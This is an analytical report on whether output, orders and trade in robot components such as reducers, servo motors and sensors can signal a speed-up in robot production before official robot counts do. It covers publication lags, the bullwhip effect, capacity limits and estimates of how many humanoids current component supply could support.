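# Robot component supply chains as early signals of an accelerating robot build-out

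## Robot components and how finished robots are counted

Robot makers need gearboxes, motors, sensors, screws and control electronics before they can finish a robot, and they buy many of these parts from other firms. Output, trade and orders of the parts might therefore show a change in the pace of robot building before counts of finished robots do. Production statistics, customs records, company accounts and the history of earlier robot booms can help determine whether this happens, and how many months earlier the change appears.

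An early answer would matter most if robots began to build robots on a large scale. An industrial explosion is a hypothesised phase in which automated factories build more automated factories and physical output grows ever faster. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) note that robotic arms already help manufacture other robots. They leave this loop out of their projections because they expect it to matter only after many capable robots are in use.

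The start of such a phase would be hard to see in annual statistics. If robot output began to double every six months and a statistical body published each year's total the following September, factories would by then be making robots at about five times the average rate for the year reported. The first doublings would also start from a small base, and a few thousand extra humanoid robots would barely change a world total of about 600,000 industrial robots a year.

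### From the controller to the arm

A servo motor moves the elbow of a factory arm. The robot controller, the electronics that compute and command the motion of all joints, sets the angle the elbow should have at each instant, and the motor turns towards that angle. An encoder on the motor shaft measures how far the shaft has actually turned, and the drive electronics use this reading to correct the motor continuously.

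*Industrial Robot Reducer Comparison* (2026), by the Chinese robot maker EVSINT, explains that the motor runs at several thousand revolutions per minute with little torque (turning force), while a loaded arm has to move slowly, forcefully and accurately to within a fraction of a degree. A precision reducer between the motor and the arm reduces speed and increases torque. Robot makers use three main kinds of reducer.

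In a strain wave reducer, or harmonic reducer, the motor turns an oval cam inside a thin, flexible toothed cup. The cam presses the cup outwards so that its teeth mesh with a rigid outer ring at two opposite points, which travel around the ring as the cam turns. The cup typically has two teeth fewer than the ring, so a full turn of the cam shifts the cup by two teeth. If the cup has 200 teeth, that is a hundredth of a turn, so 3,000 revolutions per minute become 30 and the torque rises a hundredfold, minus friction losses. The reducer is light and has almost no play.

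An RV reducer does the same job in two stages. Ordinary gears slow the motor somewhat, then drive cycloidal discs that roll against a ring of pins. Many contact points share the load, so the unit is stiff and resists shocks, but it is bulkier. In a planetary reducer, several small gears circle a central one.

The arm segment attaches to the output side of the reducer. Some joints also have a torque sensor, which measures the force at the output and lets the controller detect when the arm has touched something. Where a limb needs to push or pull strongly in a straight line, designers may replace the reducer with a planetary roller screw, in which threaded rollers between a shaft and a nut turn rotation into linear motion. An actuator combines the motor, the reducer or screw, and the sensors in one housing.

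Six-axis arms and humanoids use these components in different proportions. According to EVSINT, an arm built for payloads of 50 to 200 kilograms usually has RV reducers in the base, shoulder and elbow, which bear the whole load, and strain wave reducers in the three wrist axes, where compactness matters more, for a total of six. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid typically contains 20 to 40 reducers, so one humanoid can use as many reducers as three to seven factory arms. Their reference design has six planetary and four cycloidal or RV units, and their supply figures imply that it also has about a dozen strain wave units. A humanoid may also need roller screws, which a standard six-axis arm does not use. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) attributes the difference to purpose, since industrial robots tend to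 have fewer joints, each chosen for a specific task.

Analysts disagree about which gears humanoids use. Denain and Rivière treat cycloidal and RV reducers as common in elbows. Mou (2026), in *Interact Analysis Examines Market Outlook for Gearboxes and Geared Motors*, finds strain wave and planetary gears in most humanoid actuators, and cycloidal gears only in specific models, chiefly at the waist, hip and knee. If Mou is right, RV reducer output is currently a signal about heavy factory arms and carries very little information about humanoids.

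Even a data series that covers the right kind of gear combines sales to several kinds of buyer. According to Mou's figures, robots of all types accounted for 35 percent of world revenue from precision gears in 2025. Gears for industrial robots brought in $878 million. Gears for humanoids brought in $16 million in 2024 and about five times as much a year later, but that was still only some 2.5 percent of the whole market, so the increase barely showed in total gear sales.

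### From component order to published count

The process that ends with a robot being counted in published figures begins when a robot maker orders reducers and motors. The supplier delivers them sooner if it has them in stock than if it must make them. The robot maker assembles and tests the robot, then ships it to a customer, a dealer or an integrator (a firm that builds robots into production lines). After the robot is installed, an association or statistical office collects the figures for the period and publishes them.

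Robot counts are taken at different points on this path, with some measuring production and others shipments or installations. Shipments and installations differ enough that the International Federation of Robotics' yearbook has a section defining the two terms, listed in *Contents WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025). Stocks can build up between any two steps. Mou blames the weak market of 2024 largely on excess inventories from 2023, together with weak investment. Sales of precision gears to makers of industrial robots fell by about a fifth that year, from $1.0 billion to $790 million, while robot production fell by less than 4 percent. An estimate of robot output based only on gear revenue would therefore have greatly overstated the decline.

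Three terms keep the timing straight. The physical lead is the time by which a change in a component series precedes the same change in robot output. The publication lag is the time between the end of a period and the release of its figures. The net lead, which is what an observer gains in practice, combines them:

net lead = physical lead + publication lag of the robot count − publication lag of the component series

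If reducer output turns upward three months before robot output, and reducer figures are published one month after the period ends but robot counts nine months after, the net lead is 3 + 9 − 1 = 11 months. Eight of those months come from the publication schedule and would remain even if reducer and robot output moved at the same time.

The formula leaves out the length of the period each figure covers. An annual total combines twelve months, so a surge that begins in January first appears in published figures about twenty months later. A surge that begins in November may be too diluted to notice until the edition after that. Monthly figures dilute a surge much less, but they vary more from one release to the next.

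### The counts that component data have to beat

The standard worldwide count of robots comes from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's umbrella association. Its latest yearbook, *World Robotics 2026*, appeared on 24 September 2026 with figures for 2025. The accompanying release, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, reports more than 600,000 new installations of industrial robots, up 11 percent on the year, and a record 5 million robots in operation. *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend*, in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita, gives the installations as 603,000. China accounted for 354,000 (59 percent) of them. For 2026 the federation had only a forecast of 655,000 installations, although almost three quarters of the year had passed.

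The delay arises because the International Federation of Robotics surveys robot suppliers, and it was still inviting them to send in data on 18 March in its *Call for Participation in IFR Robot Statistics* (2026). Some results come out sooner. The federation's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026), published on 18 June, three months before the yearbook, gave a preliminary count of 38,000 installations for the United States, close to the September figure of almost 38,500. Analysts who need a world total before the yearbook have to estimate it. In April, Denain and Rivière used roughly 570,000 robotic arms for 2025, some 5 percent below the later count of industrial robots, though the two categories may not match exactly.

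Japan's figures are published much sooner. The Japan Robot Association's *マニピュレータ、ロボット統計 受注・生産・出荷（用途別）実績*, a quarterly table of its members' orders, production and shipments, was online for April to June 2026 within four weeks of the quarter's end. Members produced 51,437 units, 11.4 percent more than a year earlier, and exported about 85 percent of what they shipped. The table is only partly comparable with the world count because it omits non-members and includes machines that place electronic components on circuit boards, which made up half of the quarter's orders by value. Orders for finished robots are themselves an early signal, so component data has to improve on the table's order figures as well as its production counts to be useful.

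China's National Bureau of Statistics is faster still, publishing each month's output of industrial robots within about three weeks. Its count and the federation's clearly cover different machines. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, puts the country's annual production of industrial robots at 556,000 units. That is more than the 542,000 the federation counted as installed worldwide in 2024, even though the worldwide figure also includes robots made in Japan and Europe.

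### Humanoids have no agreed count

Counts of finished humanoids are inconsistent as well as slow to appear. The three widely circulated estimates for 2025 are over 10,000, about 16,000 and about 18,000. Each comes from a different market research firm and measures something different.

The lowest estimate is from Interact Analysis. Mou wrote in February 2026 that world production had grown from just under 2,000 units to over 10,000. By June the firm had doubled its figure. *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* puts 2025 production at more than 20,000 units, of which only about a tenth went into real-world applications; most of the rest went to research, data collection and entertainment. The earlier figure looks too low given the firm's later detail. *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly* (2026), in Wiley Industry News,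 attributes more than 5,000 deliveries each to two Chinese makers, Unitree and AgiBot, which would leave almost none of the earlier total for other makers.

The figure of about 16,000 comes from Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) and refers to installations, including robots used for data collection or research. Denain and Rivière give the same round number for production. IDC's estimate is the highest of the three. The Chinese broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported it as around 18,000 shipments, six times the previous year's total, with about 5,200 from AgiBot. Only 1,300 of AgiBot's robots were full-size. According to Tarre's *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (2026), IDC includes machines of human-like or semi-human form and estimates cumulative orders at more than 35,000, about twice its shipment figure.

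A fourth firm, Omdia, put shipments at about 13,000, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). Omdia attributes 5,168 units to AgiBot, 4,200 to Unitree and 1,000 to UBTECH, a maker in Shenzhen, for a total of roughly 10,400. Counterpoint's percentage shares for the same three companies imply about 10,200. The two firms therefore agree closely on the leaders, and the whole gap of 3,000 robots comes from the smaller makers, about which outsiders have the least information. For Tesla, for example, Counterpoint's share of nearly 5 percent implies almost 800 robots, whereas All About Industries gives Omdia's figure as 150.

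The federation's own figure, its first for humanoids, is about 7,000 sold in 2025, counted under much stricter rules. The release, carried in Notimérica's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, limits the count to full-size machines above 140 centimetres for commercial and professional use. Legs are optional, and consumer and military robots do not qualify, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. The release describes these robots as intended for uses beyond research and entertainment, but Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told reporters that research institutions, and companies gathering training data for AI models, had bought many of them. The federation also bases its service-robot statistics on a sample of 238 suppliers and does not scale them up to the whole industry. Definitions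 of "full-size" vary too. UBTECH uses a threshold of 160 centimetres in reporting its 1,079 sales for the year, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026).

Estimates of robot numbers based on parts need to account for the robots' size. A waist-high demonstration robot and a full-size warehouse robot each count as one shipment, but they need joints of different strength and often different numbers of joints.

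More recent shipment counts still differ, although they suggest that it is easier to agree on growth than on totals. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gave about 19,100 shipments for the first half of 2026, against 5,100 a year earlier. Nine days later, Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) put the half-year total above 22,000. The totals differ by about 15 percent, but both reports imply that shipments rose to nearly four times their level a year earlier.

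### What "earlier" means for each count

The reducer series from the example above, with a physical lead of three months and a publication lag of one month, would perform very differently against these alternatives.

| Robot count | What it measures | Period | Publication lag | Net lead of the reducer series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Federation of Robotics | Installations worldwide | Year | About 9 months | 11 months |
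| Japan Robot Association | Members' production | Quarter | Under 4 weeks | At most 2.9 months |
| National Bureau of Statistics of China | Output in China | Month | About 3 weeks | 2.7 months |
| Counterpoint Research | Humanoid shipments worldwide | Half-year | About 7 weeks | 3.7 months |

Almost any monthly series on parts will give an earlier signal than the federation's yearbook, even if parts have no physical lead over finished robots. Any advantage over the Chinese monthly robot figures has to come from that physical lead. If the lead were one month and the parts figures took two months to appear, the net lead would be negative, and an observer would do better to watch the robot figures.

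Humanoid counts are published quickly, but they get revised and differ between sources. Counterpoint published its total for 2025 two weeks into January, and Interact Analysis doubled its own between February and June. A parts-based estimate of 20,000 humanoids, made in early 2026, would have been about twice the Interact Analysis figure at the time and about right four months later. It would still be nearly three times the federation's count of 7,000. Anyone claiming that component data ran ahead of humanoid output therefore has to specify which count, and which edition of it, they are using.

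## Why component orders might move before robot output

A robot maker's reducer orders in any month reflect its production plans for a later month. If reducers take three months to arrive, the April order depends on how many robots the company intends to build in July.

The company also keeps reducers in stock so that a late delivery does not stop the assembly line. To enlarge that stock it has to order more reducers than it uses, and to shrink it, fewer. These two needs give a simple model of component orders:

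O(t) = a × R(t + L) + [S(t) − S(t − 1)]

O(t) is the number of parts the company orders in month t, and a is the number of those parts in one robot, taken from the bill of materials. L is the lead time in months between ordering a part and building it into a robot. R(t + L) is the number of robots the company plans to build in month t + L. S(t) is the stock it wants to hold, so the bracketed term is the change in that target since the previous month.

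Suppose the company wants a stock worth m months of use, and its output grows by a constant fraction g every month. The target stock then grows as fast as output, and the formula becomes:

O(t) = a × R(t + L) × [1 + m × g / (1 + g)]

The terms in the bracket are constant over time, and planned output L months ahead is a fixed multiple of output today, so orders and robot output grow at the same rate. If both rise by 6 percent a month, an analyst who already has the robot figures learns nothing more about growth from the order figures.

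Component orders and robot output grow at different rates only when output growth is about to change. Take a company with a two-month stock of components and a three-month lead time, whose output has been growing by 2 percent a month, a doubling time of almost three years. It now plans to grow by 6 percent a month, which would double output in a year. Its orders jump by 13.5 percent in the month it adopts the plan and rise by 6 percent a month from then on, while robot output grows at the old rate for another three months. After that the growth rates match again, and orders give no further early signal until the next change of plan.

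### What a two-month stock does to orders

When a robot maker plans to raise output, its component orders can jump for one month by a much larger percentage than output will, because it also has to add to its stock. Suppose a company builds 100 robots a month with 6 reducers in each and keeps two months' supply, or 1,200 reducers. In April it decides to build 120 robots a month from July. It will then need 720 reducers a month instead of 600, and its target stock will rise from 1,200 to 1,440.

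| Month | Robots built | Reducers for robots planned three months ahead | Added to stock | Reducers ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 100 | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| April | 100 | 720 | 240 | 960 |
| May | 100 | 720 | 0 | 720 |
| June | 100 | 720 | 0 | 720 |
| July | 120 | 720 | 0 | 720 |

Orders jump by 60 percent in April for a 20 percent rise in output. They then fall by a quarter in May, although the company has not changed its plan or built any extra robots yet. An analyst who assumed that output would rise as much as April's orders would expect three times the actual increase, and one who looked only at the change from April to May would expect a decline.

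The swing grows again one step further up the chain. Suppose each reducer needs one bearing, and the reducer maker also holds two months' stock. If it mistakes the 960 orders for the new normal, it orders 1,680 bearings in April, up from 600. In May it learns that it needs only 720 a month, so it has too many bearings and orders only 240.

Orders can also change because a company wants to keep more or fewer parts in stock. If the same company worried about future deliveries and raised its stock from two months' supply to four, it would order 1,800 reducers in one month, three times the usual number, without building any more robots. After a slump, surplus stock can reduce orders. A company that entered April with 600 surplus reducers would order only 360 that month, a fall of 40 percent just before its output rose by 20 percent. Makers of industrial robots had large surpluses of this kind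 after 2023, according to Mou.

The table also assumes that the company knows in April what it will build in July. If demand rises unexpectedly, the company can use reducers from its stock and raise output at once. With 1,200 in stock and 600 more arriving each month, it could build 120 robots a month for ten months before running out. It would order more reducers long before then, but orders and output would rise in the same month, so the physical lead would be zero.

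### The bullwhip effect

In the bullwhip effect, swings in orders grow as they pass from buyers to suppliers. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997), the best-known account of the effect, gives the example of Hewlett-Packard. Resellers' orders for the company's printers swung much more than customers' purchases did, and orders to its chip division swung more still.

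Lee and colleagues start from an ideal case in which a firm orders exactly what it sold in the previous period. This requires that the firm does not use past sales to forecast, its supplier can always deliver, placing an order has no fixed cost, and prices stay constant. Dropping any one of these conditions produces one of their four causes of the bullwhip effect.

The first is forecasting, which they call demand signal processing. A firm that sees sales rise expects part of the rise to last, so it replaces what it sold and also raises its target stock. Their model gives the order as:

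order = latest demand + k × (latest demand − previous demand), with k = ρ(1 − ρᵛ⁺¹) / (1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the fraction of a change in demand that carries over to the next period, and v is the number of periods a delivery takes. If ρ is 0.8 and delivery is immediate, an increase of 100 units in demand raises the order by 180 units. If delivery takes three periods, the same increase raises the order by 336 units, because the firm has to cover more periods of higher expected demand.

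Slow delivery of robot parts is a reason to expect exaggerated orders, but it does not guarantee them. *Deepbullwhip* (2026), which presents a supply chain simulation tool, attributes the especially strong swings in semiconductor supply to manufacturing lead times of 12 weeks or more. However, *Operational Research* (2023), a review of research on such swings, reports that longer lead times do not always make them larger, because the result depends on the pattern of demand.

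Forecasting probably matters most for humanoids, because their makers plan to build far more robots than they have sold. UBTECH aims to produce 10,000 humanoids in 2026, according to Jacobs in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. That is about nine times its full-size sales in 2025. If the company orders parts for the whole plan, its orders will rise whether or not customers buy the robots.

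EYOU Robot, a Shanghai firm, sold 95,000 robot joints in 2025 and expects to ship more than a million in 2026, according to Global Times' *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (2026). Khaleej Times' *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) reports that a Chinese industry ministry official expects the country to build more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026. That is about five times the roughly 20,000 shipped worldwide in 2025, but EYOU expects its own shipments to grow about twice as much. The company may be taking customers from rivals, selling to makers of non-humanoid robots, or supplying robot builders that want larger stocks of parts, or its forecast may be too optimistic. Its sales figures would look the same in the first three cases.

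The second cause is rationing, which applies whenever robot parts are scarce. Suppose two robot builders each need 600 reducers, but the maker can deliver only 1,000 and divides them in proportion to orders. If both order 600, each receives 500. If one orders 900 instead, it receives the 600 it needs and the other receives 400. Both therefore have a reason to exaggerate, and the maker may receive orders for 1,800 reducers when the builders need only 1,200. Lee and colleagues conclude that such orders have "little or even negative" value as information.

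Contracts can limit the exaggeration. Lee and colleagues describe a common type in which the buyer sends a forecast 18 weeks before delivery. The buyer may change the figure by up to 30 percent four weeks later and by up to 15 percent four weeks after that, and then has to buy the final amount. Orders under these contracts are much better evidence of planned robots than orders a buyer can cancel for free.

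The third cause is batching. Buyers that plan production monthly often place their orders at about the same time, and Lee and colleagues mention manufacturers that receive over 70 percent of a month's orders in its last week. Batching could distort weekly figures for robot parts, but the distortion would largely disappear from quarterly ones.

The fourth cause is price changes, which lead buyers to stock up when a product is cheap. Suppliers seldom run promotions on robot parts, but expected trade barriers could have a similar effect. Shah reports in *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 by 2030 as deployment ramps* that J.P. Morgan thinks the United States may impose tariffs after finding that imported robotics threaten national security. Robot builders would have reason to import parts early if they expected the tariffs to cover them. Steadily falling prices have the opposite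 effect, because builders pay less if they wait.

### How large the swings are in practice

Most companies amplify demand, but by less on average than the worked example suggests. Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, studied the accounts of US public companies from 1974 to 2008 and inferred orders from the cost of goods sold and changes in inventories. About two-thirds of the companies amplified demand, and on average the variance of orders was 15.8 percent higher than the variance of demand. For industrial machinery, the category closest to robot making, the figure was 28 percent.

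The pattern is similar in China, where *An Empirical Study of the Bullwhip Effect in China* (2014) finds amplification at more than two-thirds of over 1,200 listed companies. *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect Using Two-Echelon Data* gives a larger estimate, with variability increasing by an average of 90 percent from buyer to supplier. It links American suppliers to their major customers and so observes both sides of the transaction.

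At the industry level, Cachon, Randall and Schmidt (2007) find in *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* that most US manufacturing industries do not amplify demand. Strongly seasonal industries tend to smooth it, since they can prepare for a predictable peak by producing in quieter months. Of the 75 industries in the study, 39 amplified demand in the original data, and 61 did after seasonality was removed.

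Bray and Mendelson explain much of the gap between the two kinds of study by pooling their companies into industries. The average effect falls from 15.8 percent for single companies to 5.5 percent for narrowly defined industries and slightly below zero for the broadest ones. One company often restocks while another destocks, so the two cancel out in the total. Seasonal smoothing happens across companies at the same time, so it remains in the total.

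National figures for reducers or motors also pool many companies, so a jump in a national total is less likely to come from one builder's restocking than a jump in one supplier's orders is. Pooling does not help if all builders raise their stocks together, as they might at the start of a boom or ahead of a new tariff.

A broad customer base also steadies the demand a supplier sees. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Networks* reports that most firms' orders vary more than their sales, but the demand reaching suppliers does not become correspondingly more variable further up the chain. Nikolay Osadchiy, one of the researchers, says in Emory Business (2020) that orders are on average 19 percent more variable than demand. Gear makers that sell to many industries would benefit more from this smoothing than a joint maker that supplies a few humanoid companies.

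An industry's position in the supply chain still affects how strongly its output responds to demand. Ferrari (2022), in *Inventories, Demand Shocks Propagation and Amplification in Supply Chains*, estimates that when final demand grows one percentage point faster, output grows about 0.5 points faster in industries close to consumers and 1.2 points faster in those at least six production steps away. Inventories increase the response of output by about 20 percent.

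Component makers may also even out their own production. *Production Smoothing and the Bullwhip Effect* finds amplification in 99 percent of 162 car models, although manufacturers deliberately smoothed production of three-quarters of the models by at least 5 percent. If reducer makers do the same, their output will swing less than the orders they receive and may change direction later.

Most of this research measures the size of swings, but an early signal depends on their timing. Bray and Mendelson come closest to addressing timing, by asking how far ahead companies knew about the changes in demand behind the effect. They attribute 51 percent of the effect to changes that companies learned about less than a quarter ahead, and 30 percent to changes they knew about more than three quarters ahead. Only the longer notice gives a builder plenty of time to order parts before it has to raise output.

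Machine tools, which cut and shape metal, offer direct evidence on timing, though they are equipment rather than components. *Upstream Volatility in the Supply Chain*, a 1995 working draft by Anderson, Fine and colleagues, shows machine tool orders changing by more than 50 percent from year to year while US economic output moved by 2 or 3 percent. The industry turned down before the rest of manufacturing but lagged early in recoveries, because customers stopped buying equipment at the first sign of trouble and waited for firm evidence of recovery before resuming. Orders for robot parts could follow the same pattern if builders cut them quickly in a slump and use up old stock when demand returns. They would then be a better early signal of a downturn than of an acceleration.

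### When makers of a part reach full capacity

So far the supplier has been able to deliver whatever robot makers ordered. But robot makers can't get as much as they want of the binding component, the part whose supply currently limits robot production. According to Shah, J.P. Morgan counts hands and actuators among the current bottlenecks for humanoids.

Suppose reducer makers together can produce 12,000 units a month, enough for 2,000 robots with 6 reducers each. Robot builders now want to make 2,800 robots a month, so they order 16,800 reducers. Reducer output stays at 12,000, so an analyst with only production figures would see growth stop while demand was still rising.

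Other measures would also show the excess. The book-to-bill ratio rises to 1.4, and the backlog grows by 4,800 units a month. After five months the backlog reaches 24,000 units, and a new customer waits two months longer than before. Prices may also rise, unless long-term contracts fix them.

The backlog also keeps the end of a boom from showing up immediately in output. If new orders then fell by nearly half, to 9,000 a month, the makers could keep producing 12,000 a month for another eight months by working through the backlog, unless customers cancelled. Cancellations are likely if the backlog includes exaggerated orders, because a builder that placed the same order with two suppliers needs only one of them to deliver.

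When reducer makers are at full capacity, their output is a good guide to how many robots builders can finish in the next few weeks. Builders cannot finish more than 2,000 a month, however many customers are waiting. They also have little use for more motors and sensors than those robots need, so a shortage of reducers may weaken orders for parts that are plentiful.

Suppliers that expect the shortage to last will build new plants, and those plans become public long before the parts exist. The German company Schaeffler intends to start making strain wave reducers in Germany in 2027, according to Factor Automotor's *Schaeffler desarrolla componentes para robots humanoides a bajo costo*. It will press parts into shape in seconds instead of cutting away metal, and it claims 25 percent lower production costs. If new plants end the reducer shortage, a different part will limit robot output, and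 analysts will have to watch that part instead.

Investment costs more to exaggerate than an order does, but it still depends on expectations and sometimes on public money. A Reuters examination of China's humanoid industry, carried by Khaleej Times, found that manufacturing capacity was outpacing commercial demand and that major companies relied on subsidies. A new factory there shows that someone expects a robot boom, which may never happen.

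Prices are also an ambiguous signal, because they can fall during rapid growth. Global Times reports that advanced robot hands that cost tens of thousands of yuan a few years ago now sell for about 10,000, partly because more companies make the parts. Longer delivery times are a clearer sign of rising demand, though a strike or a shortage of raw materials can also cause them.

### When the link between part and robot breaks

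The order model treats a, the number of parts per robot, as fixed, but engineers can change it. If a redesign cuts the reducers in a humanoid from 30 to 24, a company can build 25 percent more robots without buying more reducers. More radical designs eliminate reducers altogether. The Japan Times' *China robots conference spotlights the changing face of humanoids* (2024) describes arms by Wisson Technology that use air-driven artificial muscles instead of motors and reducers and sell for about a tenth of the price of conventional ones. A shift to such arms would lower reducer orders while robot production grew.

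A redesign can also halt orders for a while. *Tesla halts Optimus robot production plans as hardware woes mount*, by Liao and Wang, reports that Tesla stopped buying parts for its humanoid, Optimus, in mid-June 2025 because of hardware problems. Tom's Hardware lists these as overheating joint motors, short-lived transmissions and weak batteries. The car news site Electrek cites suppliers who said Tesla had not announced a cut in its parts orders and would resume buying after design changes that might take two months.

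The halt did precede a weak year, in which Tesla by all estimates fell far short of its target of at least 5,000 humanoids. But no one could have told from the order data alone whether the programme was failing or pausing briefly before mass production, since a company has no reason to stock joints it is about to replace.

Whether a supplier sees such a halt in its orders depends on where the robot maker buys its parts. The research firm TrendForce (2025) expected almost no effect on Taiwanese suppliers, because Tesla made the motors, sensors and control modules itself or mostly bought them in the United States. A robot maker that produces its own actuators places no orders for them, even if its output is rising fast. It still has to buy materials and smaller parts such as bearings and magnets, but many other industries buy these too, so robot demand is harder to detect in those orders.

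Orders at a single supplier can also mislead, because robot builders may shift business to another. Japan's Harmonic Drive Systems long held a strong position in high-end strain wave reducers, and Chinese manufacturers have gradually taken business from foreign makers, as Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026) describes. Orders at a Chinese maker can therefore grow rapidly while robot output stays flat, and orders at a Japanese maker can shrink during a boom. Adding up orders across all suppliers removes most of this error, but a builder may still hold extra stock while it tests a new supplier's parts.

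### Conditions for an early signal

Component orders should lead robot output when builders plan their expansion and parts take longer to arrive than existing stocks will last. The lead is longest for parts made to order and shortest for standard parts that distributors keep in stock. Component production gives less warning than orders, because part of the lead time has passed by the time the supplier finishes the part. If a reducer leaves the factory one month before the robot is complete and its production figures take a month to appear, those figures come out only about three weeks before China's monthly robot count.

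Suppliers' output also reveals rising demand only if they have spare capacity. If they have none, backlogs and delivery times are more informative, provided buyers are not placing duplicate orders. Robots must also account for a large share of the part's sales. By Mou's figures, they make up 35 percent of precision gear revenue, so a 20 percent rise in robot demand would add only 7 percent to the total.

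For component orders to signal robot output, the number of parts per robot and the share that builders buy from outside have to stay roughly constant. Comparing orders for several components across suppliers helps to check this. Redesigned joints might raise reducer orders but leave controller orders unchanged, and a change of supplier moves sales from one firm to another without raising the total. If orders for reducers, servo motors and controllers all rise at many suppliers and stay high after the first months of restocking, a planned increase in robot output is the most likely explanation.

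## How many robots the world's component supply could support

Denain and Rivière set out to estimate how many robots the world could build if demand suddenly became almost unlimited, and which part would run out first. They started from 2025 production and, in the process, collected most of the numbers needed to estimate what share of each part goes to robots.

| Robot type | Production in 2025 | Doubling time on the 2022–2025 trend |
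|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | About 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | About 3.5 years |

CENA (2026), a Chinese electronics newspaper, reported a similar figure for humanoids, with about 17,000 shipped worldwide, 14,400 of them by Chinese companies. The doubling time is less dependable. If it held until 2031, the world would build about 75 million humanoids that year. Denain and Rivière call this extrapolation speculative, because the trend starts from a tiny base and most buyers so far want humanoids for research or marketing. They trust the quadruped trend more, since companies buy those robots for inspection, security and surveillance.

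### Dividing supply by the parts in one robot

The calculation for each part is a single division:

ceiling = parts made worldwide per year ÷ parts in one robot

The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, which would be enough for 500,000 of the study's reference humanoids at 6 per robot. About 2 million RV and other cycloidal reducers, at 4 per robot, would also be enough for 500,000. The estimate for strain wave reducers is 12 million a year, enough for 1 million humanoids at 12 per robot.

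| Part | Humanoids per year | Quadrupeds per year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| RV and other cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | – |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 2,500,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | – |
| Ball screws | 2,500,000 | – |
| Lead screws | 2,500,000 | – |
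| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 7,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 10,000,000 |

Reducers would run out first, but only when humanoid output reached about 30 times its 2025 level. The servo motor ceiling is consistent with a world output of 100 million motors a year and 22 motors per humanoid, one per reducer. The quadruped ceilings imply that each robot uses 4 planetary and 8 strain wave reducers, a total of three per leg.

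Robots barely affect demand for more common parts. Factories make 7 billion cameras and tens of billions of bearings a year. One million humanoids, 60 times the number made in 2025, would need less than 0.1 percent of the cameras, so analysts could not detect even a boom of that size from camera sales.

All the ceilings assume that every other buyer gives up its supply. If robots could get only 35 percent of planetary reducers, which is robots' share of revenue from all precision gears, they would have 1.05 million units. Quadrupeds already need about 324,000 of those, leaving enough for about 121,000 humanoids, a quarter of the official ceiling. However, the calculation uses current output, and makers with idle machines could produce more without building anything.

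The number of parts per robot is uncertain too. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told the US Commerce Department that estimating demand for robot components is nearly impossible, because robots have no standard bill of materials and supply data are poor. CSET lists 20 to 30 or more motors for a humanoid. *BotQ*, from the American humanoid maker Figure, equates 100,000 robots with 3 million actuators, or 30 per robot. If a humanoid needed 30 reducers instead of 22, in the same proportions, the ceiling would fall from 500,000 robots to about 370,000.

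### Are there really 12 million strain wave reducers?

The strain wave figure looks much too high. Harmonic Drive's *Notice Regarding Investment to Increase Production Capacity at Ariake Plant* (2021) announced that the company would raise its Japanese capacity from 150,000 to 220,000 units a month by August 2022. The higher rate is 2.64 million a year, and the company set aside two-fifths of it for cars.

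The company's market share is roughly 35 percent according to calypsoresearch, in the investor newsletter *Humanoid Robotics*, but CSET cites 80 percent. If the Japanese plants ran at full capacity, total world output would be about 7.5 million units at a 35 percent share and 3.3 million at 80 percent.

The one independent estimate of world output is lower still. *Harmonic Drive, JP3608600008* (2026), an item on a stock market news site, cites a market research figure of 2.41 million units in 2024, at an average price of $224. This is a weak source, and its world total is less than the capacity that Harmonic Drive Systems announced for Japan alone. Either much of that capacity went unused or the count leaves out gears for cars. Car parts could explain part of the gap between the estimates, but probably not most of it. According to humanoid.guide's *Schaeffler targets 2027 for humanoid gearbox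 production*, Schaeffler says it has delivered more than 2 million strain wave gearboxes in ten years, an average of about 200,000 a year.

Chinese makers do not fill the gap either. Leaderdrive, the largest of them, reported 2025 revenue of 571 million yuan in a reply to the Shanghai stock exchange (绿的谐波, 2026, in Chinese). At $224 per unit and seven yuan to the dollar, that would be about 360,000 reducers, even if the company sold nothing else. Gasgoo's *Laifual Drive Launches IPO, Plans to List on June 30* gives Leaderdrive 27.5 percent of shipments in China's market for robot strain wave reducers, which implies a market of 1.3 million units. If the average price in China were half as high, the market would be 2.6 million units. Even with the full capacity of Harmonic Drive Systems added, the total would be only 5.3 million.

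Revenue data support the same conclusion. Mou's *Market Outlook for Precision Gearboxes and Geared Motors* (2026) reports sales of $878 million to makers of industrial robots, or 27.3 percent of the precision gear market, so the whole market is worth about $3.2 billion. Twelve million strain wave reducers at $224 each would cost $2.7 billion, and 2 million RV reducers would cost another $1 billion even at $500 each, the lowest price EVSINT quotes. Together they would cost $3.7 billion, more than the whole market, before counting any other precision gears.

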